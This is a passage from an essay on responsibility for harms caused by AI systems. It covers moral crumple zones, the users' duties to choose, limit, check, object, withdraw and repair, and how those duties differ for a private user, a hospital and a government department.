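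Maitra and colleagues base this objection on studies of the climate debate, not on the assumption that responsibility is a fixed sum. The studies suggest that public attention is limited and that stories about personal choices often crowd out stories about institutions. Maitra and colleagues also mention the view that campaigners against slavery did better to call for its abolition than for the freeing of slaves, because this directed attention to the law rather than to individual slave owners. If the public concentrates on shaming students for using chatbots, it may never ask what the companies owe those students.

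The main worry in Mühlhoff's *The Ethics of AI* (2025) is that people's everyday use of digital services supplies the data companies use to build systems for predicting and influencing others, which makes users "unwitting accomplices". But Mühlhoff thinks it makes no sense to single out one user's responsibility, because only the behaviour of the whole crowd makes these systems possible, and the crowd would carry on without any one member. Policies that rely on consumers to make better choices leave the companies' power untouched. Mühlhoff wants strict regulation and draws on Young's idea of forward-looking political responsibility to explain why citizens should demand it.

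The objection is strongest against blaming people for small contributions to harms that only a law could prevent. It is weaker in the builder's case, where one user connected one email account and a particular person lost two contracts. Asking what this user should have done doesn't distract from regulation, and the answer could show what regulation should require. Maitra and colleagues accept that users bear some responsibility, and think courts were right to penalise lawyers who cited false information from AI.

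Telling people that only governments can help also has a drawback. Mühlhoff warns that they may conclude their own behaviour makes no difference and become resigned. Companies would probably find resigned users easier to deal with than guilty ones.

### Moral crumple zones

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the person nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, even if that person had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, except that here the person protects the technology.

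One example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979. A valve stuck open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which was full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. The operators had made mistakes, but the designers had given them misleading instruments and the managers had ignored a filter that kept clogging.

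The rules for approving automated systems can have the same effect. In 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Under the certification standards that Elish describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot fails to cope, only the pilot counts as having failed. But pilots who rarely fly by hand lose practice, and people are generally bad at taking charge of an emergency at the last moment.

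Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in at least six accidents. Technicians had typed the commands, but newspapers blamed the computer. Elish notes that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned except from patients' reports of pain.

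AI agents could easily turn their users into crumple zones, who take the blame when the system fails. If an agent asks for approval 200 times a day, few people will read every request, but the company can point out that the user approved everything. Asking only before serious or irreversible actions gives the user a real decision to make. Whether someone deserves the blame depends on whether they had the information, time and authority to act differently. The operators at Three Mile Island lacked the information. McGee had warnings and could steer the car, so the jury had good reason to blame him as well as Tesla.

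### Blaming the machine to excuse ourselves

In *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, the philosopher Edward Harcourt warns of the opposite danger, "us-washing", which means criticising AI in a way that makes people look innocent. Harcourt compares this to scapegoating, in which a community symbolically loads its own wrongs onto an animal.

To show where AI's faults come from, Harcourt describes a notice on the back of a railway station cash register that told staff to smile when they gave change. Harcourt thinks a species that orders people to smile should not be surprised to have invented chatbots that commiserate with the bereaved. Consumers are not innocent victims of greedy producers either, since they want things that gratify them, and blaming only the producers would be us-washing again.

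This is a fair reply to a user who says "the AI slandered the builder" without mentioning who connected the email account. But it is too general to settle who is responsible for what. Harcourt's "we" includes both the manager who put up the notice and the cashier who had to smile. They did not contribute equally. Even if a whole society's appetites shaped the agent, the builder still needs to know who will write to the customers.

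### Duties before and after giving power

Someone who gives another party power has duties before the grant and for as long as it lasts. The first duty is to choose carefully, using evidence about the particular task and, if possible, from people who don't profit from the choice. A friend's praise of an agent's letters is weak evidence of how it behaves in a dispute.

The second is to limit the power to what the task needs. Restricting access is safer than giving instructions, because an agent can misread an instruction but can't use an account it doesn't have. The user in the builder's case could have opened a separate email account for the dispute, with no payment card attached, and set it to send only to the builder.

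A user who notices a problem should object and tell somebody who can fix it. One complaint may not change a product, but it gives the company specific knowledge of the fault. If the agent later does the same thing to someone else, the company can't say that nobody could have foreseen it.

If objecting doesn't work, or the danger is too great to wait, the next duty is to withdraw the power. With an agent, this means disconnecting its access as well as no longer using it, because it may still have scheduled tasks. People should find out how to do this before they start using the agent.

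The duty to repair arises after harm has occurred, and Kiener explains it with an idea of Gardner's. If a parent has a reason to take the children to the beach today and doesn't, that reason becomes a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow or at least apologising. Similarly, someone who fails to prevent a harm still has a reason to do what they can about it, even if they took every reasonable precaution.

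Kiener thinks people must answer for a harm, even if they weren't at fault, when they helped to cause it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. By this test, the user owes the builder an honest account of what they asked the agent to do and what limits they set, and the company owes one too. The subscriber hardly owes the same to the families of those killed in the airstrike. It is doubtful that the payments helped to cause it, and paying for a chatbot doesn't come with an obligation to guard against airstrikes the way driving comes with one to guard against accidents.

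### Checking without ceasing to trust

The remaining duty, to check what the trusted agent does, seems to conflict with trust. If trust is an unquestioning attitude, as Nguyen holds, then someone who keeps questioning an agent's work has stopped trusting that agent.

*Caveat Usor*, whose title means "let the user beware", accepts that actively looking for signs of failure is incompatible with trust, but argues that trust should come with vigilance, a readiness to suspend the unquestioning attitude if such signs appear. An experienced climber who isn't thinking about the rope will still stop if they notice a frayed strand.

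Vigilance works well if failures are visible, but a false email may leave no sign until the builder's lawyer writes. Someone has to check for harms like this before there is any warning.

Paaßen and colleagues instead argue that people can trust and distrust the same system at once. They may reasonably trust it with the tasks it was trained for and distrust it with other tasks. They may also have reasons for distrust that no improvement to the system would remove. Suppose a health insurer uses an AI system to predict customers' illnesses and set their premiums. Even if independent agencies have certified the system, customers have reason to be wary, because the insurer makes more money if it overestimates their risk. Paaßen and colleagues call this justified, careful stance "healthy distrust".

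In some research, distrustful people did better than trusting ones in unusual situations, where routine strategies don't work well. But distrust can also make people reject correct information. The psychologist Mayo recommends pausing before either accepting or rejecting a claim, though this helps less if the person knows little about the subject, which is often why they asked an AI.

Checking a small sample can preserve most of the benefits of trust. Suppose a hospital's AI reads 5,000 scans a month and makes a serious error in 2 per cent of them. If a radiologist who can recognise such errors re-reads 150 random scans without seeing the AI's answers, the chance of finding at least one error is about 95 per cent (1 − 0.98<sup>150</sup>). The hospital still relies on the AI alone for 97 per cent of the scans. Re-reading only 50 would lower the chance to about 64 per cent.

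People also have less reason to avoid checking on a machine than on another person. A house-sitter may take daily phone calls as an insult, and a friend who finds out that someone has been verifying their stories may stop telling them. Software can't take offence, so the main reason not to check it is the time it takes.

The conflict between trusting and checking matters less when other people could get hurt. Baier described trusting as delaying the accounting, and a homeowner may do that with their own house and cat. But the neighbour never agreed to delay it for the workshop. If protecting outsiders requires so much checking that little trust remains, the trustor should accept that.

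### A private user, a hospital and a government department

These duties demand more of people and organisations that know more and can bargain for better terms. The table gives examples for a user with an AI agent, a hospital with an AI that reads scans, and a department with an AI that assesses benefit claims.

| | Private user | Hospital | Government department |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Choose** | Read independent reviews and look for reports of harm. | Test the system on scans from its own past patients. | Let outside experts test the system and publish the results. |
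| **Limit** | Connect one account, and require approval before anything irreversible. | Use it only for the kinds of scan it has passed tests on. | Don't let it stop anyone's payments by itself. |
| **Check** | Look through what it has sent. | Have radiologists re-read a random sample. | Compare error rates for different groups of claimants. |
| **Object** | Report problems to the company. | Demand a correction under the contract and warn other hospitals. | Require a correction, and propose rules for all suppliers if necessary. |
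| **Withdraw** | Disconnect the account. | Keep enough trained staff to work without the system. | Keep another way to claim, and make sure the contract allows the department to leave. |
| **Repair** | Correct false messages and explain what happened. | Tell affected patients, treat them and compensate them. | Pay what it owes and reopen similar cases. |

The private user knows the least and usually has to accept the company's terms. Much of what the user can do depends on the company, because nobody can look through an agent's messages unless the company keeps a record of them. If it doesn't, the user can still refuse to connect anything important to the agent.

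A hospital can negotiate with the supplier and learn things the supplier doesn't know, such as how the system performs on the hospital's own patients. It also takes risks with other people's health. If it requires a doctor to approve every result but allows ten seconds for each, it leaves the doctor to take the blame for errors they had little chance of catching. A small hospital may be unable to run all these tests alone, but it can share the work with other hospitals or wait for their results.

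The department has the weakest excuses. It can set conditions before buying, pay for expertise it lacks and ask lawmakers to change the rules, while claimants may have nowhere else to go. A department that has to save money also gains from rejecting claims, so claimants have the same kind of reason for distrust as the insurer's customers. The department should tell claimants when an AI has assessed their claim and give them a quick way to have a person review it, even if independent testers have approved the system.
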